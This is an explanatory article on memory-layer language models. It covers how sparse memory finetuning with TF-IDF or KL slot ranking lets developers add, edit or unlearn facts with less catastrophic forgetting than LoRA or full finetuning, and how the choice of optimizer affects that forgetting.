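# Updating selected memory slots to add, edit and remove knowledge in language models

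## Memory slots and why training on new facts erases old ones

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it learns in training is stored in its parameters, billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. A trained model may need to be changed because a fact has changed, such as where someone works, because its training text contained errors, or because a developer wants to remove some information. The usual method is to train the model further on new text, but this tends to damage unrelated knowledge.

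One line of research tackles this forgetting through the design of the network. Some models have a *memory layer*, which looks up a few vectors (lists of numbers) in a large trainable table and adds their weighted sum to the computation. Each row of the table is a *memory slot*. For each token, the model reads only a handful of perhaps a million slots, so in principle a developer can write a new fact into a few slots and leave everything else unchanged. It is much less clear whether this works as well for correcting and deleting facts as for adding them.

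### How learning one fact disturbs others

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model a thousand trivia facts one after another, including that the cat in the British television comedy *Rising Damp* was named Vienna. To teach a fact this way, a training program feeds the model a sentence that states it and measures how improbable the model made the right words. The program then works out which small change to each parameter would make those words more likely, and makes those changes. A few repetitions usually suffice. But the same parameters also produce the model's other answers, so changing them can make those answers worse.

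Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, work out the side effect in a very small model. A weight matrix W turns a key k, the vector that stands for the subject of a fact, into a hidden state h = Wk, and the rest of the network reads the answer off h. One training step on a new fact then shifts the hidden state of an old fact by

Δh_old = −η (k_new · k_old) δ_new

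where η is the step size, δ_new is the error signal from the new fact, and the dot product k_new · k_old measures how far the two keys overlap. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the facts have anything to do with each other. Only the overlap counts, and keys in a real network share a good deal of structure. If the shared part makes the overlap one half, a step that moves the new fact's own hidden state by one unit moves every old fact's by about half a unit, in the same direction.

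*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. After Lin and colleagues trained all the parameters of a model on their stream of trivia, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89%.

Training a model on a single new text can change its answers on unrelated subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted an invented passage associating joy with the color vermilion into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches. Afterwards the model also gave vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. They repeated the experiment with 1,320 texts and found that they could predict the size of this effect from the probability the model had given the key word before training. The effect was strong when that probability was below about one in a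 thousand, and slight when it was above. This makes updating harder, because the facts most worth teaching a model are often the ones it finds improbable. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) also reports that forgetting is worst for old knowledge whose gradients point strongly against those of the new facts, so that a training step which improves the new answer makes the old one worse.

A language model can fail to recall a fact that it still stores. Palit and colleagues trained a model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, and then continued with new people who overlapped only with group B. Recall of group A collapsed early, partly recovered even though no text about group A reappeared, and then declined slowly and permanently. The collapse came from a shift shared by all the hidden states, which biased every answer toward those for the new people but left the old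 facts largely intact. When the researchers subtracted that shift, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. The slow decline came from small changes specific to each fact, which did damage the stored facts. Training on new facts therefore does erase old ones, but a recall test at a single moment can overstate the loss.

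### Full finetuning and LoRA

*Full finetuning* is further training that may change every parameter. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each of them. Where a layer used to compute Wx, it now computes

(W + c·BA) x

with c a scaling constant and B and A two thin matrices. The dimension they share, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 8,192 by 2,048 entries, W has about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 16, B and A have 163,840 between them.

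That makes LoRA efficient but not local, because the product BA multiplies every x that passes through the layer, whatever the text is about. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters. Full finetuning changed about 494 million parameters per step and LoRA about 9 million. They write that both methods "modify weights that affect every input".

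Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, measured how this affects unrelated text. Training a LoRA on a single fact changed the model's internal state at every position and in every layer, and also disturbed how it processed the words "The capital of France is". Training on a whole set of facts about one invented user more than tripled the model's prediction error on unrelated text, on average. The training was heavy (1,500 steps per fact, on a model of 1.2 billion parameters), and lighter training would presumably do less harm, though Li argues that some effect on unrelated text is unavoidable when an edit isn't tied to a specific memory address.

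How much LoRA forgets varies. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier findings that it often forgets less than full finetuning, but not always. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that, in an idealized network, raising the rank past a certain point increases forgetting without further improving performance on the new task. In contrast, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that a LoRA of sufficient rank matched or slightly beat full training of a small Gemma model on questions from both before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues point out that training on a few facts from a narrow domain is especially likely to cause forgetting, and on their stream of trivia facts, LoRA still lowered the model's NaturalQuestions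 score by 71%.

### From the feed-forward block to the memory layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The *feed-forward block* then processes each position by itself, and these blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that they already work rather like a memory. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

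FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

The rows of K act as keys. The block takes the dot product of the input x with each key, and f sets negative results to zero. The resulting coefficients weight the rows of V, the values, and the output is their weighted sum. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, one key responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and another to text about television shows.

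Writing a fact into such a block is difficult because many keys activate at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top prediction came from the combination of its values and differed from the top prediction of every individual value.

A memory layer keeps the keys and values but has far more of them and uses far fewer at a time. The design goes back to *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) enlarged it to 128 billion memory parameters. With that many, a model with a 1.3-billion-parameter base came close on factual questions to a 7-billion-parameter model that had used ten times the computation. Berges and colleagues replaced some of the feed-forward blocks with memory layers, as did Lin and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues, who added memory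 layers to an already trained model, tried this too. They also tried keeping the block and adding the memory layer's output to the block's, which preserves what the block had learned.

Either way, the lookup for one token goes as follows.

1. A trained matrix turns the token's internal state x into a query vector q.
2. The layer scores the slots by the dot product of q with each slot's key K_i, and keeps only the k highest-scoring slots (the "top k").
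3. A softmax turns those k scores into positive weights that add up to one: s_i = exp(q·K_i) / Σ_j exp(q·K_j), with the sum running over the k chosen slots.
4. The layer adds up the values of the chosen slots, each multiplied by its weight: y = Σ_i s_i v_i.
5. A gate computed from x scales each entry of y up or down, and a last matrix W₂ fits the result back into the network: output = W₂ᵀ (y ⊙ silu(W₁ᵀx)). Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, W₁ is another trained matrix, and silu(z) = z·sigmoid(z).

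A toy version has four slots, reads the best two, and uses vectors of two numbers. A token arrives with the query q = (2, 1):

| Slot | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.27 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | not read | (0, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | not read | (3, 3) |

The weighted sum is 0.27 × (4, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 2) = (1.08, 1.46). If the gate for this token is (1, 0.1), then (1.08, 0.15) goes on to the last matrix.

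Now suppose a training step changes only the values, and the error on this token pushes the sum in the direction (0, 1). Each slot's value moves in proportion to its weight, so slot 3 moves by (0, 0.73), slot 1 moves by (0, 0.27), and slots 2 and 4 don't move. A second token, with the query (1, 2), reads slots 3 and 2, so its sum also shifts, by 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. A third token, with the query (−2, 1), reads slots 4 and 2, so its sum doesn't change.

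The shift in an old token's sum is proportional to s_new · s_old, which is the overlap formula with slot weights in place of keys. In a memory layer, this overlap is exactly zero whenever two tokens share no slot, whereas the corresponding overlap in a feed-forward block is hardly ever zero because hundreds of keys respond to every input. The overlap can be large when two tokens share a slot, and some slots serve grammar or other general purposes that all sorts of text depend on. Lin and colleagues' method, *sparse memory finetuning*, therefore trains only the slots that the model reads often on the new data and rarely on ordinary text.

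Real tables are much larger than four rows. Lin and colleagues replaced the feed-forward block in layer 12 of a 22-layer model with a table of 1 million slots, each holding a value of 1,024 numbers. Four heads, which are parallel lookups with separate projections, read 32 slots each, so each token reads 128 slots, about 0.013% of the table. (The paper gives 1,024 reads per token in one place, but 32 times 4 is 128.) Each token therefore uses about 131,000 of the table's roughly one billion value parameters, whereas the old block used all of its 50 million parameters for every token.

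Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer splits the query in half and compares each half with its own list of about a thousand half-keys. It then combines the best matches from the two lists. Each slot corresponds to a pair of half-keys, one from each list, so the two lists cover about a million slots.

### Learned keys and n-grams

All of the above describes *learned-key memory*, in which training shapes the keys and the match depends on the model's internal state. By the middle of the network, that state reflects all the preceding text, so the model selects slots roughly by meaning. Two differently worded questions about the *Rising Damp* cat can therefore read some of the same slots, but they will also read different ones, as Lin and colleagues found with paraphrases of a fact.

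*N-gram memory* goes by the wording instead. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. In Engram, the version that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, the layer takes the last two tokens at each position, then the last three, and so on up to a set length. It puts each run through several hash functions, fixed pieces of arithmetic that turn a run of tokens into a row number, and fetches those rows. Joined end to end, the rows form one vector e. Two trained matrices turn e into a key W_K e and a value W_V e, and the layer computes a gate

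α = sigmoid( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

where h is the model's internal state at that position, d is its width, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. After some light smoothing across neighboring positions, α·W_V e joins the computation. Context thus affects how much the fetched rows count for, but not which rows the layer fetches.

Engineers like this arrangement because the row numbers depend only on the input text, so a server can keep the table in cheap ordinary memory and fetch the rows ahead of time. Cheng and colleagues did this with a table of 100 billion parameters and lost less than 3% in speed.

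Engram ignores capital letters, so (counting each word as one token) a surveyor's report on rising damp fetches the same two-token rows as a question about the sitcom Rising Damp, and only the gate distinguishes the two uses. Two mentions of the sitcom, such as "in Rising Damp" and "series Rising Damp", fetch the same two-token rows but different three-token rows. There are also far more possible n-grams than rows, so unrelated phrases are sometimes assigned the same row. Using several hash functions makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows.

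N-gram memory reached large models in 2026. DeepSeek (2026) published DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion Engram parameters beside a 552-billion-parameter *backbone* (all of the model except the memory table). Qwen (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 51 billion n-gram table parameters beside a 125-billion-parameter model.

### Adding, editing and unlearning

A developer might want to add, edit or remove a fact about the cat, and a method that does one of these well may do another badly.

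The simplest is *adding*. The model has no answer to the question, and it should learn to say Vienna.

*Knowledge editing* means changing an answer the model already gives. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) write such a request as (s, r, o → o*), where s is the subject, r the relation, o the old object and o* the new one. If the makers of *Rising Damp* had renamed its cat, the request might be (the cat in *Rising Damp*, name, Vienna → Lisbon). Researchers usually score an edit on *efficacy* (whether the prompt used for the edit now yields Lisbon), *generalization* (whether rewordings of it do too) and *specificity* (whether unrelated answers stay the same).

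After *unlearning*, which supplies no new object, the model should no longer have the fact, or should no longer show the effect of the text that taught it.

To add a fact, the developer can choose any slots that the model will read for later questions about the cat and for little else. An edit must override an answer that pretraining stored in a place nobody chose, and it must do so for every wording of the question. In an n-gram table, a reworded question may fetch rows that the edit never changed. Unlearning is more demanding still, because it must remove every copy of the fact, including any in the backbone. A model that has stopped answering "Vienna" may still contain the fact, much as the collapsed model of Palit and colleagues still contained the biographies of group A.

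Adding, editing and removing knowledge rest on different claims about storage, which people often confuse. The first is that a write changes few parameters. This is a property of the training procedure, and anyone can check it by comparing the memory table before and after the write. The second is that the trained model stores a fact in few parameters. Sparse writing doesn't establish this for facts learned in pretraining, which could have spread across the whole network. The third and strongest claim is that clearing those few parameters removes the fact, which also requires that nothing else in the model can supply the answer.

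## Choosing the slots that are specific to new data

To teach a model the name of the cat in *Rising Damp*, Lin and colleagues filled a training batch with 64 paraphrases of the fact. They estimate that the model reads between 1,000 and 100,000 of the memory table's million slots per batch. It reads some only once or twice and others for nearly every sentence, but the frequently read slots include general-purpose ones that it reads just as often for ordinary text. Sparse memory finetuning has to separate these general-purpose slots from the ones specific to the new fact.

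### Why training every slot read still causes forgetting

Lin and colleagues found that training every slot the model reads for a batch still caused catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin explains why in a blog post, *The Continual Learning Problem* (2025), with an example. Given the words "Barack Obama was", the model might read slots 53, 6111 and 9235. One might hold something about Obama, while another might help predict what sort of word comes after "was".

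Over a long run of training, the Obama slot keeps its contents because batches about other people mostly don't read it. But nearly every batch reads the "was" slot, and each one shifts it toward a value that fits the current fact. After a thousand facts, the "was" slot has changed about a thousand times, and every ordinary sentence that reads it gets a different value from the one it got in pretraining.

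Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, traced this kind of damage to individual rows in the n-gram table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A small trained network wrote 35,000 examples of word inflection, in seven languages, into a patch that the model adds to its table. The examples shared some formatting, so every one of them wrote to the same eight rows for pairs of formatting tokens. The patches on those rows grew to between 4 and 12 times the length of the original vectors. When Wu set the eight patches to zero, more than 98% of the change in the model's internal state on math text disappeared, measured at the layer where the memory enters the network. (So did an improvement in predicting that text, which means that not all of the change was harmful.)

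Shared slots also let new facts damage each other. In an earlier experiment on the same model, Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, used ordinary gradient steps to train every row that the examples in each language read. Over all seven languages, this came to 666,747 rows, or 0.21% of the table. The model's loss on math and code problems hardly changed, but its loss on the earlier languages rose as it learned the later ones, each of which shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with those before it. Wu also proves that if an input reads no changed row, the model's computation on it stays exactly the same, so any forgetting must come from changes to shared rows. This is consistent with Cai and colleagues' results from editing facts in an n-gram table, where over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved rows that the edits had changed.

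### Ranking slots by TF-IDF

Lin and colleagues score slots with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard measure in search that is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. In a document about falconry, "the" appears often but scores low because it is also common in other documents. Lin and colleagues treat each slot as a word and the training batch as the document.

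1. Before teaching the model anything, they run it over 1,000 random batches of DCLM, a large collection of web text for pretraining, and record which slots each batch reads. This is their *background corpus*. The records stay with the model and don't change afterwards.
2. For each new training batch, they count how often the model reads each slot.
3. They score every slot by comparing that count with the background records.
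4. They train the values of the t highest-scoring slots and freeze everything else, including the keys and the backbone.

The next batch gets a fresh ranking, so the method doesn't need to know where one subject ends and another begins. The score of slot i is

score(i) = [ c(i) / Σ_j c(j) ] · log[ (|B| + 1) / (n_i + 1) ]

where c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, the sum runs over all slots, |B| is the number of background batches, and n_i is the number of those batches that read slot i at least once. Adding one keeps the fraction finite for a slot that no background batch reads. If every background batch reads the slot, the logarithm is zero, and so is the score.

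Here is how three slots would score, using natural logarithms:

| Slot | Share of the batch's reads | Background batches that read it | Log factor | TF-IDF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 900 of 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.0042 |
| B | 1.2% | 4 of 1,000 | 5.30 | 0.064 |
| C | 15% | 900 of 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.016 |

By raw counts, C comes first and B last. TF-IDF puts B first, because hardly any ordinary text reads it.

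Lin and colleagues give each paraphrase its own sequence and pad the short ones to equal length. If they packed several paraphrases into one sequence, the model could copy the answer from an earlier sentence and would have little left to learn. The padding tokens also read slots, so Lin and colleagues leave those reads out of the counts.

To train only the chosen slots, they replace the table V with an expression that has the same value but a different gradient:

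V′ = mask · V + constant(V) − constant(mask · V)

The mask is 1 for the chosen slots and 0 for the rest, and "constant" marks a quantity that the program treats as fixed when it computes gradients. When the model runs forward, the two terms with the mask cancel, leaving V, so every slot that the model reads contributes to the output as usual. When the program computes gradients, only the first term carries one, so the chosen slots get their full gradient and the others get none. Gupta and colleagues multiply the gradient by the mask directly, which has the same effect.

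Masking makes each step slightly weaker. In a toy example, a token reads two slots with weights 0.73 and 0.27. If both slots train, a step of unit size moves the token's weighted sum by 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61. If only the heavier one trains, the sum moves by 0.73², or about 0.53. More steps or a higher learning rate can make up the difference.

### A rule based on KL divergence

TF-IDF counts how many background batches read a slot, but not how heavily they read it. Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, proposed a rule in May 2026 that counts the reads themselves. Their background corpus is 2,000 single examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations between people and assistants. If b(i) is the total number of times this corpus reads slot i, the two shares to compare are

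p(i) = c(i) / Σ_j c(j)  and  q(i) = (b(i) + 1) / Σ_j (b(j) + 1)

and the score is

score(i) = p(i) · log[ (p(i) + ε) / (q(i) + ε) ]

with ε a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm well behaved. Apart from ε, the scores of all the slots add up to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A slot that the new batch uses exactly as much as ordinary text does scores zero, and one that it uses less has a negative score.

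With plausible background shares, the same three slots come out in a different order:

| Slot | Share of the batch's reads | Share of background reads | Ratio | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% | 1.3 | 0.012 |
| B | 1.2% | 0.001% | 1,200 | 0.085 |
| C | 15% | 1% | 15 | 0.41 |

The KL rule now ranks C first because the new batch reads C fifteen times as heavily as usual, and A hardly more than usual. TF-IDF, by contrast, gives A and C the same log factor because 900 background batches read each of them.

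The two rules choose different slots because "specific" has two meanings. B is specific in that almost nothing else reads it, while C is specific in that this batch reads it far more than other text does. Training C should help the model learn the fact faster, since C accounts for so many of the batch's reads. But ordinary text also reads C a thousand times as often as B, so a change of the same size does much more damage in C. The choice of rule matters most when t is small; with t = 2, both rules would choose B and C.

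Gupta and colleagues compared the rules by training their model on medical exam questions. When they added memory layers with a fixed scale, the KL rule raised exam accuracy from 34.4% to 36.9%, while TF-IDF reached 34.6%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, their test of older factual knowledge, was nearly the same under both rules. When they let training adjust the scale, the KL rule scored 0.9 points higher than TF-IDF on the exam but 2.2 points lower on TriviaQA. They suggest that the KL rule keeps choosing the same heavily read slots, and that repeated updates damage facts stored there. This explanation fits the example of slot C, but the evidence is weak because the 2.2-point gap isn't much larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds.

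A month earlier, the same group had published a different KL rule in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026). That rule built the background distribution from the number of batches that read each slot, using at most 200 batches. A slot that a background batch reads 500 times therefore counts the same as one that it reads once, but for the new batch the rule still counts every read. As a result, even a batch of ordinary text would give high scores to the busiest general-purpose slots.

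Goyal and colleagues found that TF-IDF preserved older knowledge better when they trained on TriviaQA, while KL gave more stable training on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. They attribute the TriviaQA result to a conflict with a "KL constraint" that holds the model close to the background distribution. But their KL score only ranks slots and doesn't constrain how far the chosen slots move.

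### How much the ranking matters

Lin and colleagues compared the TF-IDF ranking with two simpler ways of choosing slots. Training only the top 500 slots (t = 500) taught the model about as many trivia facts as training every slot it read for the batch, with less forgetting. They also chose the top 500 by term frequency alone, which is how often the model reads each slot for the batch. The model then learned about as well as with TF-IDF but forgot more.

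At t = 50, ranking by frequency alone did worse on both measures. It presumably learned less because the most frequently read slots are used for every sentence, so a shortlist of 50 leaves little room for the slots that distinguish one fact from another. As t grows, the two rankings select more of the same slots, until both include every slot the batch reads.

The right t depends on how much new information the batch contains. For single facts, Lin and colleagues tried values between 25 and 1,000 and found 500 sufficient, which is 0.05% of the table. For paragraphs from Wikipedia, each with many synthetic rewritings, they used 10,000. Gupta and colleagues trained 512 slots in each of three layers at every step, which was about 3% of each table because their tables had only 16,384 slots. Each token also read about thirty times as large a share of the table as in Lin and colleagues' model.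 In a table this small, unrelated texts are bound to share more slots, and there are fewer unused slots to select.

Lin and colleagues also tried using the TriviaQA training questions themselves as the background corpus, and the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more. With this corpus, slots counted as common if the model often read them when processing trivia questions, so slots used only for other kinds of text were not protected.

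Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, so it is a little surprising that using it as the background data worked only about as well as using web text. Their explanation is that TF-IDF protects slots that many questions use, such as those for question answering in general. A slot that holds the answer to a single question appears in few background batches, so it gets little protection.

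In the formula, a slot that none of 1,000 background batches reads has a log factor of 6.9, and a slot that one batch reads has a factor of 6.2, only a tenth lower. Rare knowledge therefore gets very little protection, and a larger background sample wouldn't help much. Lin and colleagues suggest giving any read more weight. Cai and colleagues penalize changes to a row according to how much other text reuses it, rather than using a hard cutoff.

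### Why the optimizer matters

A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a slot stays where it is. That depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in its plain form subtracts the gradient g times a learning rate η:

θ ← θ − ηg

If g is zero, the parameter θ doesn't move. Most language-model training uses AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it computes

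m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η[ m / (√v + ε) + λθ ]

The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter toward zero whether or not it has a gradient. At a constant learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay λ of 0.1, ten thousand steps would shrink an otherwise untouched slot by about 39%. Applying AdamW to the whole table would therefore shrink even the slots the mask is meant to protect.

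Momentum, the running average m of gradients, delays part of each update. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, only a tenth of a gradient's contribution to m takes effect at once, and the rest arrives over later steps. *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, estimates that parameters keep drifting for about ten steps after their last nonzero gradient. In a stream of trivia, the slots for the *Rising Damp* cat would still be moving while the model trained on golf champions, with no sentence about the cat to correct an overshoot.

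Another problem with dividing by √v is that it makes the size of a step nearly independent of the size of the gradient. Under SGD, a slot that contributes 1% of a token's weighted sum moves far less than one that contributes 70%, but under AdamW the two can move almost equally far. AdamW can therefore take a full-sized step on a slot that barely affects the new fact but may be very important to an older one.

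Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, saw related effects in image classifiers in which only the most active neurons fire. Adam (AdamW without the separate weight decay) kept updating inactive neurons using outdated averages of past gradients, then made outsized updates when those neurons became active again. In a toy test, a gradient of 0.2 after a long gap produced an update of about 1. Many neurons stopped responding to any image, a problem that SGD without momentum avoided. Bricken and colleagues thought the outsized updates did more harm than the updates to inactive neurons. They therefore doubted that a "sparse" Adam, which skips inactive neurons, would fully solve the problem, but they didn't test one.

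Adam is safe in the special case where the mask stays the same throughout a run and weight decay is zero. A row outside the mask then has zero gradient and zero momentum at every step, so it never moves. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, met these conditions when they ran Adam over full n-gram tables attached to GPT-2, a small older model, to write 50 invented facts into them. Wu's experiment with gradient steps also met them, because it used no weight decay and restarted the optimizer for each language.

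Sparse memory finetuning loses that guarantee because the mask changes with every batch. Gupta and colleagues use a changing mask with AdamW and report that about 1.38 million memory values receive a gradient on each step. More values than that can change, and any weight decay changes the whole table.

Lin and colleagues also began with AdamW, and their method already forgot less than the alternatives. Switching to SGD reduced forgetting further. SGD needed very high learning rates, between 2 and 10, to learn as much as AdamW had, probably because each slot's gradient shrinks in proportion to its small weight in the sum. With SGD, LoRA and full finetuning also forgot less, but they learned less too.

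Lin and colleagues leave open whether weight decay, momentum or the adaptive step sizes caused most of the harm. Adam is not always a poor choice for learning in sequence. *How Weight Resampling and Optimizers Shape the Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2025) found that it kept learning new image classes with minimal forgetting. The argument against using Adam here is that the mask changes and the reads are sparse.

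### Hard cases for the ranking

When the new text closely resembles the background, as a plainly written news report might, few slots will stand out, but both rules still choose t of them, however low the scores. Under the KL rule, if a batch's reads matched the background, every slot would score near zero and the ranking would be random. Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this when they used TriviaQA as its own background, and the model learned less and forgot more. They suggest letting t vary with the input. A minimum score is another option, but the model might then sometimes learn nothing.

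Corrections to common facts are harder. Lin's blog post gives the example of a model that still has Obama as the current president, an answer the developer wants to remove. Web text mentions the president constantly, so the slots that hold the old answer probably look like general-purpose ones. A slot that takes 10% of the batch's reads and appears in 600 of 1,000 background batches would have a TF-IDF score of about 0.051, below the 0.064 of slot B, which takes only 1.2% of the reads. If t is small, training leaves the old answer in place and writes the new one to slots that are read less often. The new answer then can't outweigh the old one when the question is worded so that the model doesn't read those slots.

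The KL rule has an advantage here. If the president slot takes 0.5% of background reads, its KL score is about 0.30, well above B's 0.085, so training would overwrite it. Overwriting it would also disturb whatever else the slot does. Lin and colleagues' experiments don't show which rule is better, because they taught the model trivia and Wikipedia passages, which web text mostly doesn't contradict.

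The ranking is least reliable for abilities that the background corpus doesn't cover. If a model learned to follow instructions or refuse certain requests after pretraining, it may rarely read the slots for those abilities when processing web text, so they would look free to update. The formatting rows that Wu found would look free too if the background contained no text in that format. A slot can also be missed by chance. One that is read in one of every thousand ordinary batches has a 37% probability of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 batches. A test for forgetting can miss the same abilities as the background corpus. Gupta and colleagues, who measured forgetting only on Wikipedia text and trivia, warn that instruction following, code and reasoning may have been affected differently.

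The background also omits newly added facts. Lin and colleagues never update their stored counts, so the slots that hold these facts look as free as they did before the facts were added. Wu's seven languages damaged each other but left math and code almost unchanged, which suggests that successive additions could damage each other too. A developer could add the reads of each finished batch to the background counts, but under TF-IDF one extra batch lowers the score of a previously unread slot by only about a tenth.

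## Evidence that updating few slots reduces forgetting

A method may forget less only because it learned less, so a fair test has to measure both how much training raises the score on the new material and how much it lowers scores on *held-out* tests, which cover abilities that the new data doesn't teach. A higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting. Researchers can run each method at many settings and plot learning against forgetting to get a trade-off curve for each method. The better method forgets less at every level of learning. A single run per method is harder to interpret because the methods may have learned different amounts.

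### A model with memory from the start

Lin and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on their stream of 1,000 facts, which were TriviaQA questions rewritten as statements. Both were pretrained on the same data, but only one had a memory layer. They trained 500 slots per fact in the memory model, and they trained the ordinary model with either full finetuning or LoRA.

The F1 score of an answer combines the share of the model's words that are in the right answer with the share of the right answer's words that the model gives. If the right answer is "Vienna", then "cat called Vienna" gets an F1 of 0.5. F1 on NaturalQuestions fell by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, compared with 89% with full finetuning and 71% with LoRA. Sparse memory finetuning also learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods.

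The ordinary model's NaturalQuestions scores were low to begin with, so these large percentage drops are fairly small in absolute terms. An appendix gives its scores after training with plain SGD at various learning rates. The last column is the model's average loss per token on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A rise from 1.5 to 3.5 means the probability of a typical correct token falls from 22% to 3%.

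| Method | Learning rate | New facts (F1) | NaturalQuestions (F1) | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA or full finetuning | lowest tried | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full finetuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full finetuning | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Full finetuning | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 2 to 5 | above 0.7 | below 0.15 | below 1.5 |

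LoRA and full finetuning had identical scores at their lowest learning rates, so the first row presumably shows the model before it learned anything new. An 89% fall would take its NaturalQuestions score from 0.14 to about 0.015, and a 71% fall would take it to about 0.04.

Some of the gap between 71% and 11% comes from the optimizer, since the 71% is for LoRA trained with AdamW and the 11% is for memory slots trained with SGD. With SGD, the LoRA run in the table lost only 36% of its NaturalQuestions score. But it reached just 0.58 on the new facts, and no SGD run of either baseline reached 0.7. Sparse memory finetuning is still better, but by less than the gap between 71% and 11% implies.

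The memory model also started with higher scores, which Lin and colleagues attribute to better retention of knowledge during pretraining. Its final score on the new facts therefore overstates what it learned from the stream. But the higher starting scores can't explain the difference in forgetting. If the model ended below 0.15 after an 11% fall, it started below 0.17 and lost less than 0.02. Even as a share of the ordinary model's starting score of 0.14, the loss would be at most 13%.

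Adding a memory layer isn't enough to prevent forgetting, even though it gives the model about a billion extra values for storage. When Lin and colleagues trained every parameter of the memory model, its GSM8K loss rose to 3.87, higher than in any other run in the results table except the one where training broke the model. Much of the reduction in forgetting therefore comes from updating only a few slots.

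A second experiment used documents instead of single facts. Lin and colleagues took 100 questions from SimpleQA and split the Wikipedia pages behind them into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. For each chunk, they generated a batch of synthetic rewritings and took one training step on it, updating 10,000 slots in the memory model. Full finetuning and LoRA learned as much as the sparse method in this experiment, but again forgot more. Lin and colleagues think these baselines did better than in the first experiment because varied rewritings resemble ordinary pretraining data more than 64 paraphrases of one sentence do. The sparse method's advantage is therefore probably greatest when the new data is scarce and repetitive, as when a model has to learn from a single correction by a user.

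Lin and colleagues drew the trade-off curves by repeating the trivia experiment at many settings and measuring forgetting on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. They varied the learning rate for all three methods, LoRA's rank, scaling and placement, and the number of slots from 25 to 1,000. Across these settings, sparse memory finetuning learned more and forgot less than full finetuning and LoRA. The curve for full finetuning has few points because two of the four learning rates they tried broke the model, and they left those runs out. They searched LoRA's settings much more thoroughly, so the comparison with LoRA is more convincing.

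### Adding memory to an existing model

Most developers can't afford to pretrain a model again to give it a memory layer. Gupta and colleagues instead added three memory layers to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They first trained the new layers on 50,000 responses from OpenAssistant, with the rest of the model frozen, so that the layers produced useful output. Then they trained the selected slots on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a four-choice medical exam.

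They measured forgetting by accuracy on TriviaQA and by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. These are the averages over several random seeds, with the KL rule choosing the slots:

| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Sparse, memory added beside the block | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
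| Same, with a trainable scale | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
| Sparse, memory replacing the block | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

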